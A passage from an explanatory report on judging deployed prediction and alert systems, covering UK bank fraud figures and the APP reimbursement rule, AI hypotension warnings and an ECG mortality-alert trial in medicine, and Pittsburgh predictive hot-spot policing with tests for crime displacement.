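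A bank can learn more from its detection rate. One large bank told Frontier Economics that in 2025 it detected 53% of the value of attempted scam payments before they went through. A bank can't calculate this rate until victims report the scams it missed. Someone who buys a fake investment may not realise it is fake for more than a year, so a bank that sets a stricter alert threshold can look successful for months before the reports arrive.

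### Cases and losses in Britain

The trade body UK Finance collects fraud figures from British banks. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* separates unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal takes money without the account holder's permission, from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending it. Most unauthorised fraud is remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post.

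| | Cases in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | 3.81 million | +11% | £703.4m | −5% |
| of which remote purchase | 3.20 million | +13% | £423.5m | +3% |
| APP fraud | 248,070 | +7% | £576.4m | +19% |
| Total | 4.06 million | +11% | £1,279.8m | +4% |

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that unauthorised fraud cases fell by 17% in the first half of 2026, to 1.64 million, but losses from them fell by only 2%, to £343.5 million. This implies that the average loss per case rose by about 18%. Losses from unauthorised fraud had fallen faster in 2025, even though the number of cases rose that year. APP losses rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million.

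*UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a different count rose over the same six months. Organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database, the most for any first half of a year, and identity fraud and account takeover drove the increase. Both counts can be right, because UK Finance includes only cases in which a card or account lost money.

Fraud counts can also change after publication. The consumer organisation Which? reported in *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* that APP cases had fallen by 20% in 2024, a drop that UK Finance attributed to better detection technology and growing public awareness. UK Finance has since revised the figures, which now show a fall of less than half a percent, from 232,427 cases to 231,474.

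The revision also weakens the claim that criminals were shifting from APP fraud to remote purchase fraud. According to Frontier Economics, UK Finance's previous annual report took the fall in the first and the rise in the second as evidence that criminals were adapting. In the revised figures, APP losses rose by 5% in 2024, so both kinds of fraud were growing.

There is better evidence that banks have improved at stopping unauthorised fraud. They prevented about 70p of every £1 criminals tried to steal in 2025, compared with 67p in 2024. If the rate had stayed at 67p, losses would have been about £787 million instead of £703 million. The comparison assumes that banks counted attempts the same way in both years.

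### Chip cards and the move online

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes copying much harder. UK Finance credits chips with the fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008. Losses dropped to £36.9 million by 2016 and £4.7 million by 2025. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not yet adopted chip and PIN, so some of this fraud has moved abroad.

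A chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website, so some criminals who had been copying cards probably switched to online fraud. But people were also shopping online more, which would have increased online fraud anyway. Between 2016 and 2025, counterfeit cases fell by about 90,000 while remote purchase cases rose by nearly 1.8 million. Even if all 90,000 had become remote purchase cases, they would account for only about 5% of the rise. The share may have been larger earlier, when British banks were first replacing magnetic stripes.

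Banks made net progress on card security despite displacement. Total card fraud fell by about a third, from about 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025.

Banks later introduced one-time passcodes for online purchases. Criminals responded by tricking people into revealing the codes, then using them to make a purchase or add the victim's card to a digital wallet. This is displacement by method, though the passcodes still seem to have limited the damage. The average remote purchase loss fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes to the passcodes. Which? suggests that criminals are choosing lower-value transactions to avoid the banks' defences, which could also explain the recent growth in small unauthorised frauds. If so, the alert threshold has made each theft smaller without necessarily reducing the total. Criminals took almost as much through remote purchases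 in 2025 as in 2016, but from more than twice as many cards.

Some fraud moves from one channel to another because customers change how they bank. In 2025, fraud cases in mobile banking reached a record while losses in internet banking fell by 32%, and UK Finance links both trends to such changes. Firms also told Open Banking (2026) that fraud was growing broadly in line with the number of open banking payments, which customers make from their bank accounts through other companies' apps.

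### Scams that bank warnings do not stop

In some APP scams, a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, for example by sending a house buyer false bank details for their solicitor. Banks can often help by checking whether the name on the account matches the one the customer entered. One bank also introduced new detection rules and an indicator in its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them. Reports of criminals impersonating the bank fell by more than 70%.

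In other APP scams, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, but the investment, goods or romance is fake. The name on the account matches, and someone who believes in the investment will probably ignore a warning. Losses from these scams have grown as losses from diverted payments have fallen.

| Year | Diverted payments | Payments to the intended recipient | All APP losses |
|---|---|---|---|
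| 2020 | £220m | £201m | £421m |
| 2021 | £284m | £299m | £583m |
| 2025 | £139m | £437m | £576m |

Loss totals can't settle whether criminals switched from diverting payments to the other types of fraud, because the answer depends too much on the starting year. From 2021 to 2025, losses from diverted payments fell by £145 million and the others rose by £138 million, which is consistent with a simple switch. From 2020 to 2025, the fall was £81 million and the rise was £236 million. If diverted payments would otherwise have stayed at their 2020 level, switching could explain at most about a third of that rise. Investment scams are also growing in other countries, and UK Finance records a loss only once a bank has confirmed the fraud, so many of the investment scams in the 2025 figures began earlier.

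### The reimbursement rule of October 2024

Before October 2024, many large British banks followed a voluntary code on refunding APP victims. Firms that signed it refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms. Under the new rule, payment firms must normally refund eligible victims within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Banks can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies if a customer's vulnerability made the scam materially harder to avoid.

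The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It applies to payments between British accounts through Faster Payments, which makes near-instant transfers, and CHAPS, which people use for large sums. It excludes transfers abroad, transfers within the same bank and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Frontier Economics found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses over Faster Payments. The 88% that UK Finance cites excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. That exclusion matters because the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims in the year to March 2026 were in scope.

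A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks without taking anything from the criminal. The rule can reduce fraud only if the cost leads banks to prevent more of it, and there is reasonable evidence that it did. Frontier Economics compared scams over Faster Payments in the rule's first year with those between April and December 2023, adjusting for the usual summer peak. The value of scams was about 21% lower under the rule, a drop equivalent to £73 million a year. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new fraud controls.

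The rule took effect at every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group and instead compared firms by how much fraud they had before it. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not reduce theirs. Frontier Economics sees this as evidence for the rule, because the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose from paying refunds. Regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the highest rates were 25 to 40 times the lowest over nine months, a gap too large to be mostly chance.

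UK Finance (2026) objected that the evaluation misses scams that victims take a long time to recognise. Frontier Economics counted only losses reported within six months, which had made up 80% of the total before the rule. Its figures imply that the remaining fifth was about £87 million a year, so losses from these slower scams would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out the £73 million fall. That is possible, since investment losses in UK Finance's data doubled between 2023 and 2025, although many of those scams began before the rule. The 22% rise in APP losses in early 2026 is more worrying, because those claims probably include more scams from after the rule began.

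On the other hand, the evaluation assumes that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule. If it would have grown, perhaps because criminals were using AI to make scams more convincing, the rule prevented more than £73 million of fraud. Refunds also give victims a reason to report scams, which would hide part of any fall in fraud. This effect was probably small, since only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025.

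The £73 million drop in the headline of the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* covers only scams over one payment system. Total payment fraud in UK Finance's figures rose from £1.17 billion in 2023 to £1.28 billion in 2025.

### Whether fraud moved outside the rule

If the rule displaced fraud, fraud should have increased in the payment types it doesn't cover. The table uses Frontier Economics' estimates for consumers' payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges. The other figures come from UK Finance and include businesses.

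| APP scam payments outside the rule | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| To accounts abroad | £21m | £60m | Losses were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose as domestic scams fell |
| To cryptocurrency exchanges | £59m | £153m | Growth began before the rule, and losses fell slightly after it took effect |
| Within the same bank | £2.6m | £9.2m | The number of payments rose from 1,646 to 17,959 |
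| Through Bacs, a slower transfer system | £27.9m | £19.1m | Losses fell even though the rule did not apply |

Payments abroad are the strongest candidate for displacement because the timing and the banks' accounts are both consistent with it. One person told Frontier Economics that fraud is "like the balloon, you squeeze it, it goes somewhere else". The evaluators could not calculate how much of the increase the rule had caused. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, displacement would offset just over half of the £73 million fall, leaving fraud £34 million a year lower. Cryptocurrency scams need separate treatment because many banks had already included them in the data behind the £73 million.

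The rule also costs banks an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud prevention and administration. Frontier Economics calculates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million before allowing for displacement. If it attributes the whole increase in payments abroad to the rule and adds an estimated £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. This leaves out the distress people avoid by not being defrauded.

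Fraud can also move between banks. A criminal may persuade a victim to transfer money to the victim's own account at another bank with weaker controls, then send it on. Frontier Economics' estimate covers firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, so movement among them cannot explain the overall fall. But the evaluation did not measure how much fraud moved between banks. The rate of scam payments sent by customers rose by 64% at one firm that had started with little fraud. This could be due to fraud moving from other banks, chance or a change in the firm's customers.

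A 2025 study cited by Frontier Economics provides more direct evidence that criminals change their methods. Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller analysed 1.19 million posts on underground cybercrime forums and found that discussion of ways to get round anti-fraud technology increased after companies introduced it. The posts show that criminals were looking for alternatives, but not how much money they stole by using them.

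### What banks can reach

Banks argue that they see most scams only after a criminal has found the victim and won their trust elsewhere. According to UK Finance, 66% of APP cases start online, including through the social media advertisements discussed earlier, and another 17% start with phone calls or texts. A bank can block the payment, but it cannot remove the advertisement, disconnect the caller or arrest the organised criminals behind them. UK Finance objects that only banks have to refund victims, which it says "is not stopping fraud". It wants online marketplaces to verify sellers, and it wants technology and telecoms firms to help pay for prevention.

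The argument is largely right about where scams begin, though the 66% figure overstates the online share of losses. Scams that start online account for 32% of losses, and those that start by phone or text account for 28%. The origin of another 24% is unknown. The figures also rely on reports from victims, who do not always know where a scam began.

However, banks do control the accounts that criminals need to receive the money. Before October 2024, receiving banks generally paid nothing towards refunds, and some took in far more scam money than others. The falls of 52% to 94% at the worst firms suggest that these banks could have done much more to keep criminals from using their accounts. Banks can also help others act earlier. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a major online platform in a test, detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30%.

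The regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on the rule in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). It also promised new data by the end of the year on the platforms fraudsters use to reach victims.

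## Warnings of low blood pressure during surgery

An anaesthetist who has put a catheter in a patient's artery has a nearly complete record of blood pressure, whereas shops and platforms miss an unknown share of the harm they try to count. A recorded reduction in time at low pressure is therefore almost certainly real, but it is uncertain whether it benefits the patient. In several small trials, AI warnings reduced the time patients spent at low pressure. The largest trial of the warnings, with 917 patients, found no significant reduction in kidney injury, other complications or deaths, though it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

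### Why low pressure is associated with organ injury

Anaesthetists mostly watch the mean arterial pressure, roughly the average over a heartbeat. They commonly define hypotension, or low blood pressure, as a reading below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). As the pressure drops, the kidneys and heart can widen their own blood vessels to keep blood flowing. If it drops too far for this to work, their cells run short of oxygen.

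Observational studies fit this account. *Effectiveness of hypotension prediction index software in reducing intraoperative hypotension* cites one in which the risk of kidney and heart injury increased substantially at mean pressures below 55–60 mmHg. But it also cites a large study in which these injuries were more strongly associated with patients' characteristics before surgery than with their blood pressure during surgery. Frail patients are more likely both to have low pressure and to suffer organ injury for other reasons.

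Differences in frailty alone can produce an association between low blood pressure and kidney injury. Suppose a hospital operates on 1,000 frail patients and 1,000 fit ones, and low pressure does no harm. Among the frail patients, 60% have low pressure and 15% suffer kidney injury, whatever their pressure. Among the fit patients, 20% have low pressure and 5% suffer kidney injury, again whatever their pressure. Kidney injury then occurs in 12.5% of all patients with low pressure and 8.3% of the rest. The risk is 50% higher in patients with low pressure, but preventing every episode of low pressure would not prevent any of the injuries.

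Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about. *Causal Effect and Personalization of Intraoperative Hypotension Burden* did this for 2,726 operations and concluded that the association with kidney injury was consistent with a causal effect. This makes a causal effect more plausible, but adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. A trial that randomly assigns patients to treatments tends to balance those differences too, though some imbalance can remain by chance.

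### The index and the response to it

Edwards Lifesciences, an American medical device company, developed the Hypotension Prediction Index, a machine-learning model. It analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and produces a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a greater risk that mean pressure will fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, explain that the monitor sounds an alert at 85 and displays a pop-up message if the number stays there for 40 seconds.

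The alert has no effect unless somebody acts on it, and the right action depends on why the pressure is about to fall. The patient may have lost fluid, the blood vessels may have relaxed, or the heart may be pumping weakly. The monitor's other measurements help clinicians tell these causes apart. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) describes the 917-patient trial, in which clinicians were to act once the index exceeded 80. Depending on the measurements, they gave 250 ml of fluid, a small dose of ephedrine to raise the pressure, or a continuous infusion of norepinephrine, a stronger drug.

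*Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues, 2020) reports an early trial in Amsterdam, known as HYPE, that tested whether such a system reduces hypotension. The researchers randomly assigned 68 patients to the warning system or usual care, and 60 completed the trial. The median time at low pressure was 8 minutes with the warnings and 33 minutes without them.

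The trial's main measure also accounted for how far the pressure fell. It was the depth below 65 mmHg multiplied by the minutes spent there, divided by the length of the operation. A patient who spends 20 minutes at 60 mmHg during a 200-minute operation scores 5 × 20 / 200, or 0.5 mmHg. The median was 0.10 mmHg with the warnings and 0.44 mmHg without. Two patients died in the usual-care group and none in the group with warnings, but these are far too few deaths to show an effect on mortality.

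### When a better measurement does not mean a healthier patient

Time at low pressure is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogates save time and money because changes in them occur sooner and in more patients than deaths do. But clinicians in HYPE were working to improve the same number used to judge them in the trial, and Goodhart's law is a warning about this situation.

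In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions under which a surrogate can replace the real outcome: it must predict that outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Once researchers know a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their estimate of the patient's risk.

Suppose the risk of kidney injury is 10% for patients who spend more than ten minutes at low pressure and 5% for the others. Under usual care, 60% of patients exceed ten minutes, so 8% suffer kidney injury. With an alert, only 20% exceed it. If time at low pressure meets Prentice's criterion for a surrogate, the injury rate will fall to 6%. If the rate stays at 8%, patients with the alert must be at higher risk than other patients with the same pressure record. Low pressure may have been only a sign of frailty, or the extra drugs may have done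 enough harm to cancel the benefit.

The best-known failure of a surrogate measure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. CAST first checked that a drug suppressed them in each patient, then randomly assigned patients to such a drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

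Nothing comparable has emerged for the blood pressure index. But CAST shows why doctors want evidence about complications and deaths even when a treatment clearly improves the measurement and the reasoning behind the treatment seems sound.

### Kidney injury, complications and deaths

Most of this evidence for the index comes from the 917-patient trial, HYT. It covered major abdominal surgery in 27 Spanish hospitals and one in Jordan between October 2022 and February 2024. The staff who assessed complications did not know which group each patient had been in.

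| Outcome | With the index (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% | 0.89 (0.54–1.49) |
| Any kidney injury within 7 days | 22.2% | 25.6% | 0.87 (0.67–1.14) |
| Dialysis or similar treatment | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.00 (0.30–3.67) |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% | 1.08 (0.85–1.37) |
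| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.35 (0.36–5.12) |

The confidence interval for moderate or severe kidney injury runs from a 46% reduction to a 49% increase. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the rate, from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic. They would have needed about 9,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth, from 7% to 5.6%. Three patients in the index group and none in the other had a cardiac arrest, which could easily be chance.

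HYT also did not record how much hypotension the patients had. Clinicians evidently responded to the warnings, because 89% of patients in the index group received drugs to support their blood pressure, compared with 77% under usual care. But the trial cannot show whether the warnings failed to prevent low pressure or prevented it without helping the kidneys.

Pooling the trials does not fully solve this. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. The index reduced time at low pressure by about 20 minutes, and the odds of kidney injury were 15% lower, with a confidence interval from 36% lower to 13% higher. However, these two results come from largely different patients. The 20-minute reduction comes from the seven smaller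 trials, which had 617 patients in total, while HYT supplied 917 of the 1,310 patients in the kidney analysis.

A trial by Habicher and colleagues measured both hypotensive episodes and kidney injury in the same 150 lung-surgery patients. *Year in Review 2025* reports that the index reduced the number and length of the episodes, but five patients in the index group had kidney injury, compared with three in the other group. This would be expected if preventing the episodes did not help, but with only eight injuries in total, the trial could have missed even a large benefit.

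### Whether raising the pressure helps at all

Trials of blood pressure treatment without AI are larger, and most are discouraging. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports on two in which personalized treatment did not improve outcomes. IMPROVE-multi tested individual blood pressure targets in 1,142 German patients, and PRETREAT adapted treatment to each patient's risk of low blood pressure. ReachMD's *Higher Intraoperative Blood Pressure Targets in Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) describes an analysis of 15 trials with 15,603 adults, in which higher targets did not reduce kidney injury, heart injury or deaths.

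HISTAP, an Italian trial published in 2026, is an important exception. It enrolled high-risk patients aged 60 or over who were already taking medicine for high blood pressure. Their organs may be used to higher pressures and so need more than 65 mmHg. Critical Care Reviews' *HISTAP trial* reports that clinicians aimed for at least 80 mmHg in half of the 630 patients and at least 65 mmHg in the others. Kidney injury occurred in 23.5% of the higher-target group and 33.7% of the lower-target group, or about one fewer case for every ten patients treated to the higher target.

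The difference was in mild and moderate injuries. Four patients in each group had severe kidney injury. Eight patients died in the higher-pressure group and six in the other. More patients in the higher-pressure group also needed norepinephrine and blood transfusions. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, or from a fall in urine output, so a mild case is partly a surrogate for the lasting damage patients fear.

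HISTAP also suggests that 65 mmHg may be the wrong threshold for some patients. The average pressure was 88 mmHg in one group and 77 mmHg in the other, both well above 65 mmHg. A measure like the one in HYPE, which counts only pressure below 65 mmHg, would miss much of that difference.

This result leaves the question open even for people with high blood pressure. *A sub-study of the POISE-3 randomised trial* (Garg, Marcucci and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,307 patients who were taking medicine for it and had, or were at risk of, arterial disease. Aiming for at least 80 mmHg during surgery and stopping their medicine around the operation did not reduce kidney injury. HISTAP combined its target with continuous monitoring and a set plan for giving fluids, which may explain why it succeeded. More evidence is coming from GUARDIAN, a trial of tight pressure control with a planned 6,254 patients.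 BiotechHunter's *The GUARDIAN Trial* lists 31 December 2026 as the completion date for the trial's main data collection.

### Whether the index adds to the pressure reading

Even if preventing hypotension helps, a hospital may not need AI to do it. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) argues that the index mostly reproduces the current blood pressure. In a study of 100 patients, the two had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that the order of one exactly determines the order of the other. In other studies, the index passed 85 as soon as mean pressure fell to about 71–73 mmHg. Several comparisons also found that a simple pressure threshold distinguished coming hypotension from false alarms as well as the index did.

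Michard and colleagues blame how the developers selected the training data. If the examples without hypotension come mainly from periods when blood pressure was well above the hypotensive range, a model can score well just by predicting hypotension whenever pressure is already fairly low. It may do much worse at telling which patients at 72 mmHg will drop further.

They also estimate that between one-third and two-thirds of alerts are false. The share is hard to measure because if a clinician responds and prevents the episode, the alert looks false. Treating a patient unnecessarily has risks. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues, 2021) reports a 99-patient trial in which the index reduced hypotension but increased the time patients spent at high pressure, probably because of overtreatment.

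Rellum and colleagues partly defend the index. They analysed 448 hypotensive episodes in 91 Amsterdam patients whose clinicians could not see the index. Its pop-up messages were right about twice as often as an ordinary alarm set at 72 mmHg. But this advantage largely disappeared when the researchers made the ordinary alarm wait 40 seconds, as the pop-up messages did.

| Alert | Average warning before hypotension | Alerts followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
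|---|---|---|---|
| Index, pop-up after 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index, immediate sound | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg, immediate | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | About the same as the pop-up | 50% | 0.5% |

Rellum and colleagues reply that monitors do not yet offer a delayed pressure alarm and that nobody has tested one in a trial, whereas the index has reduced hypotension in several trials. They add that a high correlation does not capture timing, since the index could still rise a useful minute before the pressure falls. These are fair reasons not to treat the index and a delayed alarm as interchangeable in practice. However, by their own figures, most of the advantage seems to come from waiting 40 seconds, which needs no machine learning. Dutch researchers have since published the plan for a randomised trial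 comparing the index directly with a pressure alarm, *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026).

### An AI alert judged by deaths

Researchers in Taiwan evaluated a different medical AI by counting deaths. Their software reads an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. Lin and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises it. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients, under the care of 39 physicians, to two groups. For one group, physicians received the AI's report and a warning if the patient's risk was high.

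Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died from any cause, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. If the groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, so the benefit could be very small. The reduction was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the AI had classed as high-risk, where the death rate was 31% lower. This is evidence that the effect is real, because those were the patients the physicians were warned about.

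Counting deaths from any cause avoids the problem that CAST exposed. If the warnings had led doctors to order a dangerous procedure, the resulting deaths would have counted against the AI. The trial also did not measure success by the AI's own output, so a fall in high-risk warnings would not have counted as success.

The result still needs confirmation. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes that several of the trial's authors declared a financial interest in the system. That trial was also the only one in the internal medicine review with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of a related alert, for weakly pumping hearts, that found no difference in deaths (4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it).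 This was not a replication, because the AI looked for a different problem and deaths were a secondary outcome. The share of patients who had a heart ultrasound was also almost the same in both groups, at about 17%, so the alert had little chance to save lives by prompting more scans.

### What other deployers can borrow from medicine

A shop, platform or bank can adopt much of this standard. Before installing a system, it can decide which harm it wants to reduce, and then measure that harm separately from the system's alerts. It can test the alert together with the staff's response, because an alert only prevents harm if someone acts on it. It can also have the results assessed by people who do not know where the system was in use, as HYT did. In most shops, the employees who use facial recognition also write the incident log, so they know where it was in use.

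The main difficulty is that medical trials usually assume that treating one patient leaves the others unaffected. This assumption is reasonable for blood pressure, because preventing hypotension in one patient does not cause it in another. It is less certain for the electrocardiogram alert, because the same physicians treated both groups. If the warnings drew their attention or scarce intensive-care beds away from the comparison patients, the trial would have overestimated the benefit.

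With theft, the assumption can fail badly. Suppose a chain has 50 shops with 100 thefts each a month, and it randomly chooses 25 of them to get cameras. If 20 thefts then move from each shop with cameras to one without, the shops with cameras will have 80 thefts each and the others 120. The trial will show a one-third reduction even though the cameras prevented no thefts. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop thieves from moving between them.

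Unlike kidney injury, theft and fraud also change as offenders adapt to a system. A well-run trial of a fraud model may therefore go out of date within months, even if it measured the right outcome.

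## Predicted crime hot spots in Pittsburgh, where displacement was tested

When police patrol one street more often, an offender can walk to the next. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, looked for this displacement when they tested software that predicted for the Pittsburgh police where serious violence was likely. Violence fell by about a quarter in the places officers patrolled and did not rise on adjacent blocks. This is some of the best evidence for any system discussed so far, but the counts were small, and the study would not have detected crimes that moved further than the next block.

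### How the software chose where to patrol

The software divided the city into a grid of small cells. Each week it used past crime records to predict which cells were most likely to have a homicide, rape, robbery or aggravated assault. Some of these cells were chronic hot spots, which have a high rate of violence year after year, so police can find them on an old crime map. Others were temporary hot spots, where violence rises briefly, for example because of a feud, and police need a forecast to find them before the violence happens.

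Uniformed officers made extra patrols for 12 months in hot spots that covered about 0.5% of the city's area. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, the program aimed to prevent serious violence without increasing arrests, by predicting places rather than individuals.

The experiment used a crossover design, in which areas alternate between treatment and control. The software also predicted hot spots in the control areas, but officers did not make extra patrols there. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so comparing them separates it from the effect of the patrols. Because the areas alternate, each is compared partly with itself, and a high-crime area does not count toward only one group.

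### Fewer violent crimes and almost no arrests

The patrolled hot spots had 71 serious violent crimes, 25.3% fewer than the 95 in the control hot spots. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found the reduction statistically significant. A simpler calculation from the two counts alone gives a 95% range from 49 fewer crimes to one more, so the reduction is probably real but its size is uncertain. The university's research institute had earlier announced a 34% reduction, according to Route Fifty's *One City Rejected a Policing Algorithm* (2020).

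Officers made more than 24,000 patrols, about 1,000 for each violent crime prevented, but only four arrests. The patrols must therefore have worked mainly by deterring offenders rather than jailing them. The low number of arrests is reassuring for anyone who fears that crime prediction leads to mass arrests, although it leaves out people whom officers stopped and questioned. It also makes displacement more of a concern, because nearly everyone who was deterred was still free to offend somewhere else.

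The percentage reduction was greater in temporary hot spots than in chronic ones, and adding temporary hot spots spread the patrols over more of the city. The number of Black and other non-white victims fell by 39.7%. These results suggest that people living near the patrols benefited from them, but each result is based on only part of an already small count.

The same problem affects the comparison between foot and car patrols. Suppose officers had covered half the hot spots on foot and half by car, and violence had fallen by 40% with foot patrols and 10% with car patrols. With so few crimes, chance could easily produce a gap that wide. A police chief could not safely choose between the two based on this experiment.

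### How much displacement the test could have missed

To look for displacement, Fitzpatrick and colleagues counted serious violence in the cells adjacent to each hot spot.

| | Without extra patrols | With extra patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes in predicted hot spots | 95 | 71 |
| Crimes in adjacent cells | 163 | 149 |
| Adjacent cells observed, times weeks | 11,869 | 12,135 |

If the adjacent cells had kept the same rate of violence while officers patrolled next door, they would have had about 167 crimes. They had 149, or about 18 fewer. The estimate is therefore more consistent with diffusion of benefits than with displacement.

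However, the 95% range from these raw counts runs from about 53 fewer crimes to 18 more, so up to 18 of the 24 prevented crimes could have moved next door without the test clearly detecting it. The paper's regression gives a narrower range with an upper end close to zero, which would rule out nearly all displacement to adjacent cells. A regression can be more precise because it accounts for predictable differences between places and weeks, but that precision depends on the model being right. Substantial displacement next door is unlikely on either calculation.

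Neither calculation covers crimes that moved further away. Suppose the rest of the city had 1,000 serious violent crimes a year. Chance alone could raise or lower that number by about 60, so nobody would notice another 24.

Crimes could also have moved from the patrolled hot spots to the control ones, like the thefts in the example of the 50 shops. If each group would otherwise have had 83 crimes, a shift of 12 would have produced the observed counts of 71 and 95. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because offenders would have had to travel to a few particular blocks in other parts of the city. But a smaller number of crimes could have moved, and some offenders could have waited until the patrols had moved on.

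### When patrols increase the count

Extra patrols can raise recorded crime even when actual crime falls, because officers come across offences that nobody would have reported.

If software uses those records to decide where officers go next, the error can grow. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed this in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They fed drug crime data from Oakland, California, into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When Lum and Isaac simulated officers finding extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it rated further crime in the same neighbourhoods as even more likely.

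PredPol replied that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions from any deployment. The study shows what can happen when police use such an algorithm with the wrong data, not what happened in Oakland.

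*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved mathematically why the loop occurs. In a simplified example, two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and the software sends the only patrol to whichever district has more offences on record. District A starts with 11 on record and district B with 10. The patrol goes to A and finds 20 offences, which raises A's total to 31, so the patrol returns to A the next month. If it finds 20 every month, after a year A has 251 offences on record and B still has 10.

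Reports from residents only partly solve the problem. If residents of each district also report five offences a month, the totals after a year are 311 for A and 70 for B, so A still appears to have more than four times as much crime. Ensign and colleagues also found in their model that reported incidents weaken the loop but can't entirely remove it. Their remedy is to change the software's input, in essence by giving less weight to offences discovered in places that police visit often.

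Counts of serious violence are less prone to this error than counts of arrests. An arrest happens only if an officer decides to make one, and police seldom learn of drug possession unless they look for it. A homicide leaves a body, and victims or witnesses often report robberies and stabbings whether or not a patrol is nearby. The error can still affect counts of violence, because many rape victims never go to the police and officers have some discretion over whether to record an assault as aggravated. But if the Pittsburgh patrols led police to record a larger share of violent crimes, the true fall in violence was larger than 25.3%.

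### Bogotá and the search for small shifts

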